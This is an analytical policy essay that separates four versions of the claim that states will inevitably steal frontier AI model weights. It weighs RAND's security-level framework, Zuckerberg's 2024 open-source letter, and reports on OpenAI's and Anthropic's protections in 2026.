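# Strong and weak versions of the claim that states will inevitably steal frontier AI weights

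## Four versions of the claim and the terms needed to test them

In debates about AI policy, people often say that states will inevitably steal the weights of frontier AI models, which are among the most capable of their time. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A government that obtained a copy could run the model on its own computers, free of the developer's restrictions. People usually have in mind China stealing from an American company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some conclude from the claim that developers may as well publish their models, while others conclude that development should move into something like the wartime Manhattan Project, with similar guards and secrecy.

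People who say that states will inevitably steal frontier AI weights often mean different things. "Inevitably" can mean that nobody could prevent the theft at any cost, that private companies could not prevent it, that companies have not prevented it so far, or that it is bound to happen eventually. Evidence that settles one of these claims can leave the others open.

### Weights and what it means to steal them

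A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, the very large collection of numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, is the source of most of the vocabulary in this debate. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model: the data, the improvements in method, and the computing power, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

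A thief avoids those costs. According to RAND, to use the model, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and the thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Running costs grow with use, so a state would need many chips to serve a stolen model to millions of people, but far fewer to use it for a weapons programme or a hacking unit.

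*Lock down the labs*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness essay series on advanced AI, describes a model's weights as "a large file on a computer". The file can run to terabytes, but copying it would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, by Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), observes that the victim of information theft usually still has the information, although its value to the victim has changed. In American law, the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section (2021) applies to a person who copies, downloads or transmits a trade secret without authorisation to benefit a foreign government, as well as to one who carries it away.

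Theft of weights means obtaining a usable copy without authorisation, whether by hacking or any other route. RAND's list of 38 attack methods, grouped into nine categories, includes bribery, extortion, tampering with equipment before delivery, and armed break-in.

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. It needs separate treatment because the distiller ends up with different weights and never has to enter the place where the developer stores the originals. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes distillation as an established and often legitimate technique, but calls the campaigns that American companies disclosed in February 2026 "industrial-scale theft". A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), refers to "deliberate, industrial-scale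 campaigns to distill" American models. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods because its subject is "theft, copying, or mimicry". Even if such campaigns count as theft, they are weak evidence about weights, since a company could keep its weights perfectly secure and still have its model's abilities copied through the service it sells to the public.

Know-how is also a separate target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. An engineer can remember these and reveal them in conversation, so they are harder to contain than weights, but they do not give the thief a finished model.

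### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, against each.

| Attacker class | What one operation can draw on | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
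| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus a state's resources | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| OC5 | About 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers |

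An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. Its billion-dollar budget understates the attacker's resources because it covers only the specific operation. A state that already has undisclosed software flaws, intercepted cables and recruited agents can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

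A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of the attackers at its level, but the definition of SL5 is weaker, saying only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the attackers at that level. So a developer that reached SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024, would still have no guarantee of stopping them.

A security level can also mean either a result or a list of measures. RAND defines each level by the attackers that the system stops, then lists the measures that experts estimate are the minimum needed to stop them. Three decades earlier, when the American government graded computer systems by the "Orange Book", Littlewood and colleagues argued that such grades record how extensive the safeguards are, and that nobody can infer from a grade how well the system will withstand attack. A company that reports meeting SL3 may therefore mean that it has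 completed the list, or that it has grounds to think the attackers would fail.

### The versions in words

For all four versions, a "determined state" is one that gives the theft a top-priority operation, OC5 on RAND's scale.

The impossibility version is that no defence would stop such a state, however much the developer spent and whoever helped. This is an extreme position, but some of the experts RAND consulted thought that no system could ever be a serious hurdle for OC5.

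According to the private-firm version, an adequate defence exists, but a private firm cannot afford it or cannot organise it alone. Money may be the lesser problem, since a company cannot buy a government's legal powers or its intelligence files on job applicants. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, allows for this version by stating that private-sector approaches may be insufficient for some of its requirements.

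The not-yet version is the claim that today's developers have not built a defence that would stop a determined state. It leaves open whether they could build one with more money, more time or a different attitude.

The time-horizon version is that theft becomes certain, or nearly so, over a long enough period, rather than within a fixed one. Whether that matters in practice depends on the useful life of the weights, which is how long a stolen model would still give the thief an advantage.

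### The same versions as statements about one probability

These descriptions still leave room for argument about what "stop" means. Littlewood and colleagues offer a way to tighten them. They proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker must spend before a breach occurs. If E is that effort, which nobody knows in advance, the security of a system is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. The probability that the attack succeeds is 1 − R(e). "Effort" is deliberately broad, taking in money, skill, elapsed time, and even the size of a bribe.

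For weights, it helps to make the defence and the time explicit in this formula by writing p(e, d, t) for the probability that an attacker who keeps up an effort e obtains the weights from behind defence d within time t. Let e* be the effort of a top-priority state operation, renewed when one attempt is exhausted, and let T be a fixed period such as two years. Let r be the highest probability of theft that still counts as "stopping" the attacker, set here at one in ten for illustration. RAND's "most" does not specify a figure, and two people who agree about every fact may still disagree about whether a defence stops the attacker because one sets r at a tenth and the other at a thousandth.

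| Version | What one varies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | The defence, over everything that anyone could build | p(e*, d, T) is above r for every d |
| Private-firm | The budget and powers behind the defence | p(e*, d, T) is above r for every d within a private firm's reach, but not for every d |
| Not-yet | Nothing; the defence stays as it is | p(e*, d, T) is above r for the d in place today |
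| Time-horizon | The time | p(e*, d, t) approaches 1 for every d as t grows |

Economists of security often start from the opposite of the impossibility version. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains the Gordon–Loeb model, which economists use to work out how much a firm should spend on protection. The model assumes that more spending can bring the probability of a breach arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero. If that held against top-priority state operations, then for any r above zero some budget would be enough, and the only question would be whether a company could afford it. But the assumption was made to study investment, and it is not evidence about what a thousand intelligence officers can do. The fact that the probability never reaches zero doesn't help the impossibility version either, because if r were zero, that version would be true of every secret and therefore of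 no interest.

### How the versions bear on one another

According to the impossibility version, no defence of any kind is adequate. It therefore implies one part of the private-firm version, that no firm can adequately defend its weights alone. People who hold the private-firm version usually add that a government could do what the firm cannot, which contradicts the impossibility version.

That negative half in turn implies the not-yet version for every firm that works without state help, because anything such a firm has built is something a private firm can build. The implication doesn't extend to firms with state help, because a developer whose weights sat in a military facility under government guard might be safe even though no company could have achieved that security alone.

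None of these implications holds in reverse. If adequate protection required a national intelligence service to vet every supplier, the private-firm version would be true but the impossibility version would be false. If a company could afford adequate protection but chose to spend the money on chips, the not-yet version would be true of it but the private-firm version would be false. Break-ins at today's companies, however many, therefore cannot establish either of the stronger versions. But a single unaided firm that could be shown to withstand a top-priority operation would refute all three versions for the period in question.

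The time-horizon version is separate from this chain. If engineers could build, for any period a customer named, a system with less than a one-in-ten chance of theft over that period, the impossibility version would be false for every fixed period. Yet if each system left some steady risk, however small, theft would still become nearly certain for each of them over a long enough time. The time-horizon version is only the claim that every defence fails over some long enough period, which can differ from one defence to another. This is much weaker than the impossibility version, which requires a single period over which every defence fails.

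It also assumes that attackers keep trying and do not run out of ideas. Littlewood and colleagues noted that a system under no attack can go on indefinitely without a deliberate breach, and that attackers tend to abandon a line of attack once they have exhausted it. Attackers also invent new ones. Which tendency is stronger for model weights is an empirical question, and calendar time alone does not determine the answer.

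### "Could be stolen" and "will be stolen"

Every condition in the table takes the attack as given. It describes what would happen if a state tried. To get from there to "will be stolen", one must add the premise that a state does try, and tries hard enough. For a single possible operation the relation is simple:

probability of theft = probability that the state mounts the operation × probability that it succeeds.

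If there is a 50 per cent chance that some state launches a top-priority operation against a given model during its useful life, and such an operation would succeed 90 per cent of the time, the chance of theft by that route is 45 per cent. That is a serious risk, but it is far from inevitable. The figure would be higher if a second state had the same ambition.

Littlewood and colleagues wanted to separate a system's resistance to attack from the amount of attack it faces, which depends on its surroundings. RAND's feasibility scores partly combine the two. They estimate how likely a single operation is to carry out a given method of attack, and they include the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the costs and risks. They also mostly assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic protection. A high score therefore should not be read as the chance that a state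 could steal a well-guarded model.

The premise that states will try to steal weights is open to question. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) gave China two motives for taking weights, know-how or chips: to lift its own industry, and to undercut American markets and influence. Lohn also thought that China appeared to be running a different race from American companies, which pursue the most capable systems regardless of cost. China may still want the weights, but it is less clear that it wants them enough to use one of its few top-priority operations on them, ahead of military and diplomatic targets, particularly if distillation provides much of the benefit for less.

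The premise is easier to accept when the defence is weak. If a standard operation is enough, a state can run a hundred or more a year, so it needs only mild interest in the weights to try. Against strong defences, the claim requires a state that cares a great deal about getting them. AI Frontiers argues that a government-led AI project would give rivals that motive, because they would think nearly any effort justified.

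### What a precise claim has to state

A claim about the theft of weights needs four details before anyone can check it.

Testing the claim requires specifying whose weights it covers, because developers differ and one developer may use the same model in different ways. RAND distinguishes training, research, internal use, service to the public, and copies that run on a customer's premises. The claim doesn't cover openly published weights, since nobody needs to steal them.

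The claim needs to specify the attacker. Naming "China" is not enough, because a leading state can mount operations of very different sizes. The attacker's location also matters. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state working in secret, and warned that companies have a much harder time against intelligence services that use state power in their own country.

The *defence* assumed in the claim may be the present one, the best a firm could manage, or the best anyone could build. Which defences are practical also depends on what the model is for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that could be built now with proven technologies, but their limited connectivity and fixed software suit national security work better than a public chatbot.

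*How long.* RAND's definition of SL5 names no period over which the protection must last, although the attacker it describes works for years.

With these terms filled in, the claim might be that a top-priority Chinese operation would have a better than even chance of copying a named company's best model within two years if the company's security stayed as it is now. People can still disagree about whether that is true, but they will all be judging the same claim.

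### A worked example: Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that American companies could not deny their models to China by keeping them closed, as some people wanted. He wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make it harder. If all models were closed, he expected that a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would miss out.

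The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and thumb drives of that capacity exist. But taking the weights this way is easy only if nothing slows the copying. RAND argues that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, and its measures for SL4 include hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave.

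In Zuckerberg's claim, the weights are those of most technology companies, the attackers are unnamed adversaries with unstated budgets, and the defence is whatever those companies have now. He gives no time period. This is the not-yet version. He also implies that companies could operate in a way that made theft more difficult, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing would help.

His conclusion needs a stronger claim, because it concerns a policy that would run for years and cover models that did not yet exist. The obvious rival policy is to keep the models closed and guard them better. To rule that out, he needs the negative half of the private-firm version and a reason to think that governments will not step in. The impossibility version would also suffice, but it is stronger than he needs. He could instead rely on a forecast that companies could protect their weights but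 will not do so until it is too late. That may be the most plausible reading of what he meant. His remark about present practice is some evidence for the forecast, but practice in 2024 is a poor guide to what companies will do once the models are worth far more.

On any of these routes, his argument also depends on adversaries trying to steal the weights and succeeding while the weights are still useful. If China copied a closed model after three years, when better ones were freely available, the owner would still have kept most of the advantage. The letter's complaint about start-ups and universities is unaffected because it does not depend on theft.

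## The 2024 RAND report that called the highest security level currently not possible

Zuckerberg gave no evidence about how hard it would be to protect a model. RAND had published a detailed study of the subject two months earlier, in May 2024. Its statement that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" supports the not-yet version and part of the private-firm version, though out of context it can sound like expert confirmation that theft is inevitable. The study counts against the impossibility version, because RAND also described what developers would have to build to reach SL5.

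### How RAND made its estimates

Sella Nevo, then director of RAND's Meselson Center, led the study with RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. They interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in government national security posts, and six more were prominent in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

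The team began by listing 38 attack methods in nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence that the method had succeeded in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. The categories are: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting, planting or pressuring people).

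The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops to debate them in person. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. RAND disregarded any claim that a method was infeasible for a class of attackers who had already used it.

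The scores for two of the categories show how much the estimates vary:

| Category | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining the access control system (4 methods) | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Human intelligence (5 methods) | 1 | 1 | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

A top-priority operation scores 5 on every method in the human intelligence category. Its scores against access control systems run from 2 to 4, so the experts expected even the best attackers to fail more often than not with at least one of those methods. This is little comfort to a developer, since an attacker can choose another route, but the experts as a group did not think such an operation would be unstoppable whichever method it used.

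### What SL4 and SL5 would require

RAND used the scores to decide which defences belonged at which level. If a class of attackers scored above 1 on a method, the matching level had to include a defence against that method. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences through further rounds of consultation.

RAND's requirements for SL4 are demanding, although it did not call that level impossible. The developer needs about 100 security staff, at least ten of whom have dealt first-hand with capable state attackers. It must keep the weights in physically separate systems behind four independent layers of defence. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the storage requirements, and thought that popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review. The experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which keeps data inside protected hardware while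 a chip works on it. The technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, so RAND asked for it only "when available".

For SL4, RAND suggested hardware that caps the data leaving the protected system at, for example, 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to copy everything. But a thief may not need everything, because a model can work tolerably well with less precise weights, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size. If that is right, a cap calculated from the full file would hold for at most two years, and the developer should calculate it from the smaller figure. The time-horizon version of the claim could be true of such a system but matter little if the leak took longer than the useful life of the weights.

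For SL5, RAND raised the number of independent layers to eight and asked for protection equivalent to that of highly classified government information. Except when a model is in production, its weights would stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. For production, RAND proposed a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that uses a cryptographic key without releasing it. The AI version would hold the weights and run the model but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing implementation, and many questions remained about how to build one, including how to keep the weights synchronised across many chips during training.

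### The passages and their limits

RAND stated its pessimistic conclusion in three places, with different wording each time. In the summary, RAND (2024) wrote that protecting models "interacting with the internet" from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". It added that the necessary measures might take a long time, such as five years, and that it was unclear whether anyone would adopt them without prompting. At the start of its account of SL5, RAND wrote that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". At the end of that account, it wrote without qualification, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and added that carrying out all the SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

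"Currently" dates the claim to 2024, but the word alone does not rule out the impossibility version, because something that is never possible is also not possible now. RAND's statement that it had avoided solutions that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown is stronger evidence against that version. By that account, the highest level required development work that had not yet been done. The proposed device for production models fits RAND's description poorly because many questions about it were still open, so RAND's confidence in it was an untested engineering judgement.

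The five-year figure is also an example, not a forecast. RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, and noted that they had not yet fully done so. The recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. The private-firm version of the claim cannot explain why this work was unfinished, because the companies could have taken these steps themselves.

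They could also make a large difference. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98 per cent confident in each of 50 employees with full access to the weights. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. With 20 such employees, it falls to 33 per cent. If a theft needed two of the 20 to conspire, the chance would be at most 6 per cent, which is the chance that at least two are disloyal. These figures assume that each employee's disloyalty is independent of the others'. RAND's list for SL3 includes both kinds of measure, allowing no more than 20 people to make copies and requiring several people to approve each copy.

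The claim is about SL5, so it applies only to top-priority operations. Anyone who quotes it to show that a capable state could take the weights whenever it liked ignores that limit. SL4 may be enough if no state ranks the weights among its few highest priorities.

RAND probably used "achieving SL5" to mean completing the list of measures, since its next sentence is about those measures. A developer that has not completed the list might still withstand an attack. Some of the experts thought even the SL3 list would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would be enough.

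The two passages about the internet concern only models that are connected to it. A company that sells access to millions of customers needs a connection, but a company training a model, or a government using one for classified work, may not. The impossibility version has to cover these isolated uses too, and the two passages do not. But they also don't show that isolated models were safe in 2024. The sentence about SL5 contains no exception for isolated models, and RAND listed fully isolated networks among the measures that developers still had to begin. The attack methods listed in the report also include ways of reaching isolated networks.

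RAND's remark about the national security community gives the private-firm version some support, and Anthropic later used it to explain a change in its own policy. But RAND said only that help is "likely" to be necessary for "all" the measures, and the help it had in mind is fairly modest. For example, government agencies might give developers a short list of trusted hardware suppliers or advise them on tamperproof enclosures. RAND did not think the government had to accredit the facility. A company could receive all this help and still run its own security, so the remark is weak support for moving AI development into a government project.

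### Unsolved and unsolvable

Jeffrey Ladish, executive director of the nonprofit Palisade Research and a former member of Anthropic's security team, drew a similar distinction in a February 2024 talk, when only RAND's short interim report was available. He thought AI companies were not on track to secure their weights, and guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. But he also thought the problem needed no new fundamental science and was among the most tractable in AI safety. In his view, engineers already knew how to write secure code and build secure hardware, and mostly had to apply that knowledge to a very complicated system, with some new research and development.

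Ladish was more worried about incentives. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind rivals that did not. Like the forecast Zuckerberg may have had in mind, this is a prediction that firms *will not* protect their weights adequately, rather than that they *cannot*. A rule that imposed the same cost on every competitor would remove much of the disadvantage, at least within one country.

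Ladish stressed that he was not speaking for RAND's team, but Nevo has taken much the same position. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state, and that America would be years away from doing so even if national security depended on it. Nevo thus accepts the not-yet version of the claim but rejects the impossibility version, since the essay proposes a programme to reach SL5 in two or three years. The programme would begin with small pilot facilities that run models without training them, and go on to full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

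Nevo also accepts something close to the private-firm version. He thinks a highly secure data centre is unlikely without support from the American government, which would own the full-scale facilities and operate them with companies. He argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm a compromised system could cause, and that they cannot match intelligence agencies at counterintelligence or at simulating a state's attack.

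Government involvement does not guarantee security, though. Ladish described how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors, and took 22 million records from the federal government's personnel office. The American government had strong reasons to protect the information in both cases. These thefts count against assuming that a state can protect whatever a company cannot, but they do not show that every government defence must fail.

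RAND's sentence is now more than two years old. In February 2025, Lahav and Nevo complained in *The AI Security Landscape* that the industry had not sufficiently addressed many of the report's warnings. By May 2026, Thiergart and colleagues had drafted their standard for SL5. In a July 2026 RAND interview, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, Nevo said that the data centres RAND had recommended to the government and AI companies would be robust against even the most capable states, although protecting large digital systems from them was "extremely difficult". In August, RAND published a design for facilities that are meant to run trained models at SL5 and that it considers buildable with proven technologies. RAND therefore no longer holds that SL5 is impossible for running trained models. However, this is a design, not a working facility, and it does not cover training.

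### What expert estimates can establish

RAND's method is good at showing that an attack is possible, because one documented case is enough and RAND found real cases for the vast majority of its 38 attack methods. RAND also interviewed national security experts, many of whom said the public had never learned of the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about. A study confined to published cases would therefore underestimate the best attackers.

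The scores are much less useful for estimating the chance of an actual theft, partly because they assume a poorly defended target and partly because RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remained. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt succeeds about 22 per cent of the time. If the attacker can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. The same scores are consistent with both figures, and a defender who detected the first attempt could change the 70 per cent figure.

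Expert opinion is also least informative about the attackers who matter most here. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and RAND considered their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 deeper and more conceptual. A middling score can hide this disagreement. For example, the average estimate of an attack's chance of success would be 50 per cent if half the experts said 10 per cent and half said 90.

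The pessimists' best argument is that states may well have methods that defenders don't know about, which a list of 38 known methods cannot include. In 1985 the researcher Van Eck showed publicly that an eavesdropper could recover information from the electromagnetic radiation that digital equipment gives off. According to Lahav and Nevo, several states had been using the technique since the Second World War.

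RAND proposes using many independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If eight layers were independent, an attacker with a 75 per cent chance of breaking each one would get through all eight about 10 per cent of the time. But a single unknown technique that worked against several layers at once would invalidate this calculation. The impossibility version therefore depends largely on whether anyone can build layers that fail independently, and interviews cannot settle that question.

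Attack trials would help, and Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems using a state's full range of techniques. One successful attack would show that a defence had failed, but proving that a defence works is much harder. To be 95 per cent confident that an attack has less than a one-in-ten chance of success, testers would have to see about 29 independent attacks fail in a row, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. At four a year, that would take more than seven years, and the system and the attackers' methods would both change in that time. No realistic exercise could fully imitate the length and budget of an OC5 operation either.

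## How well OpenAI and Anthropic were protected in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed against crime syndicates and insiders. Anthropic had already said in two risk reports that year that its protections did not cover capable state attackers. These reports and two successful trial attacks are strong evidence for the not-yet version of the claim. They are much weaker evidence for the other versions, because the companies might have been able to build better defences.

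### The reviews behind the December story

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the National Security Council and has since examined how both companies protect themselves. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

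Other outlets worded the rating differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts it "at or just below" level three, and the Israeli outlet ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), puts it at level three or slightly below. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, uses "at or below" in one place and "below" in another. The difference matters to a company worried about criminals, but it hardly affects the question about states, because RAND did not design even a complete SL3 to stop states.

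Anthropic's objection has some merit, because outsiders cannot see many of the measures on RAND's lists, such as how many people can copy the weights or how quickly data can leave a protected system. They could miss a control that exists or give credit for one that works badly, so the true level might be higher or lower than SL3. As Faisal reports it, Anthropic objected that RAND lacked access but did not offer a different rating.

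EconoTimes notes that the rating applies to the companies, not individual models. Protection can vary a lot within a single rating, since a company may guard its best model much more closely than an old one and may keep copies of the same model in several places.

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly estimates that security at frontier AI companies is broadly equivalent to SL3. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. If all these estimates are right, the companies gained at most one level in almost three years. But the estimates are rough judgements by different people, and the recent ones may rest on the same information, so they are poor evidence of a trend.

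A security level shows which attackers a defence should stop, but not how likely it is to stop stronger ones. Suppose, generously, that an SL3 company would stop 95 per cent of standard state operations (OC4). If a state launched ten against it in a year, a small share of what RAND thinks a leading cyber power can mount, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 40 per cent, assuming the outcomes were independent. The not-yet version requires only that the defence would fail against a top-priority operation, which is far larger than a standard one. If the rating is even roughly right, that version is very probably true of both companies.

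### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic divides its models into two tiers of protection. In February 2026, the higher tier, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), covered the company's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, says the aim is to make models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and lists the attackers this aim excludes.

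| Attacker | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups and most other non-state hackers | Should stop them | Should stop them |
| Insiders with access to systems that process weights | Should stop them | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | Not designed to stop them | Out of scope |
| State programmes that specifically target the company | Not designed to stop them | Out of scope |

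The row on insiders may help explain why reviewers would put Anthropic just below SL3. The company excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term it defines by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Those are the employees best placed to take the weights. Until May 2025, the exclusion was narrower and explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

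An attacker outside the standard's scope would not necessarily succeed. Anthropic requires employees to get a colleague's approval before they can access the weights, which hinders a dishonest employee even if the standard doesn't promise protection against one. Anthropic wrote that it excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is close to the not-yet version of the claim. It also implies that more investment would help, though Anthropic has an interest in thinking so because it wants customers and governments to trust it.

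Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The report kept the same exclusions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, recounts that Anthropic also said no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of stopping such attackers. Faisal adds that Anthropic said it was investing heavily to meet that standard.

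Anthropic's admission about itself is hard to dismiss, because it knows its own systems and gains little by saying publicly that spies could get in. Its claim about its competitors deserves less weight, because it cannot inspect their systems and is at best making an informed guess. This limitation matters most for Google DeepMind, which was not one of the two companies in the Financial Times story.

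Anthropic also gave reasons to expect protecting weights to get harder. As it adds computing power from more providers, some less secure than others, attackers have more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences, so companies are becoming less able to reliably stop the most capable attackers. As developers close off other ways to get at a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

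The last reason concerns whether states will try to steal weights, since better protection against distillation could push them towards theft. This effect had probably only just begun by August. Anthropic had started to replace some of the text its models produce between steps of a task with shorter paraphrases, which are less useful for training a rival. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, these defences covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust".

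In December, states gained another possible reason to spy on AI companies. Faisal reports that the American National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten cryptographic systems. According to ynet, the authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. A foreign intelligence service might want those discoveries more than it wants a model, and it would not necessarily need the weights to get them, since a mathematical discovery can fit in a document.

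Anthropic's reasons suggest that the not-yet version will stay true unless companies keep improving their defences, but not that better defences are impossible. A company has some control over the first problem in particular, because it can refuse to put its best weights in a badly protected data centre, though it would then have less computing power.

### What the published controls do

Both risk reports list ten controls on access to the weights. The controls are easiest to understand by following an intruder who is trying to get in.

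If the intruder sends an employee an infected attachment, the malicious program should not start, because employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved. A fake login page meant to capture the employee's credentials should also fail, because employees sign in with a physical security key that works only with the genuine site. A stolen token, the data that shows a computer that someone has already signed in, should be of little use, because privileged sessions expire after an hour and sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved networks. Systems that contain weights also accept only devices that Anthropic manages.

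An intruder who gets into a minor system must then reach a more important one. Anthropic divides its network into separate zones, so breaking into one does not automatically open the others. Access to the weights also requires a second employee's approval. This stops an intruder who controls one account if the second employee checks the request properly, but not one who controls both accounts or has recruited both employees.

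Finally, the intruder has to get the weights out. Anthropic blocks transfers to cloud storage outside its own perimeter and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If a model's weights filled two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about 18 days, giving the company much longer to detect the theft. In its list, Anthropic gives no figure for the limit and claims only that it makes large-scale copying slower and easier to detect. That is a much weaker claim than the one behind RAND's yearly cap for SL4, which is meant to delay a thief for years.

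By the end of August, Anthropic had gone further and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A default can have exceptions, and a company that serves a model to the public has to send out the model's answers.

These controls are most useful against people who rely on known techniques, but a state can look for ways around them. Approving software in advance doesn't help if the approved program contains a flaw its maker doesn't know about (a "zero-day"). Network zones offer less protection if someone has tampered with the equipment that separates them. Anthropic's exclusion of attackers who can build new "attack chains" (sequences of steps that exploit such flaws) therefore fairly describes where its defences are likely to fail.

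The way Anthropic distributes its models adds to the problem. In February, it offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. RAND had doubted that such services could reach SL4, which also requires more separation than dividing a network into zones provides. Anthropic also runs versions of Claude in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has at least a Secret clearance. But a thief will target the least protected copy, so securing a copy on a government network does little to protect a model that Anthropic also runs commercially.

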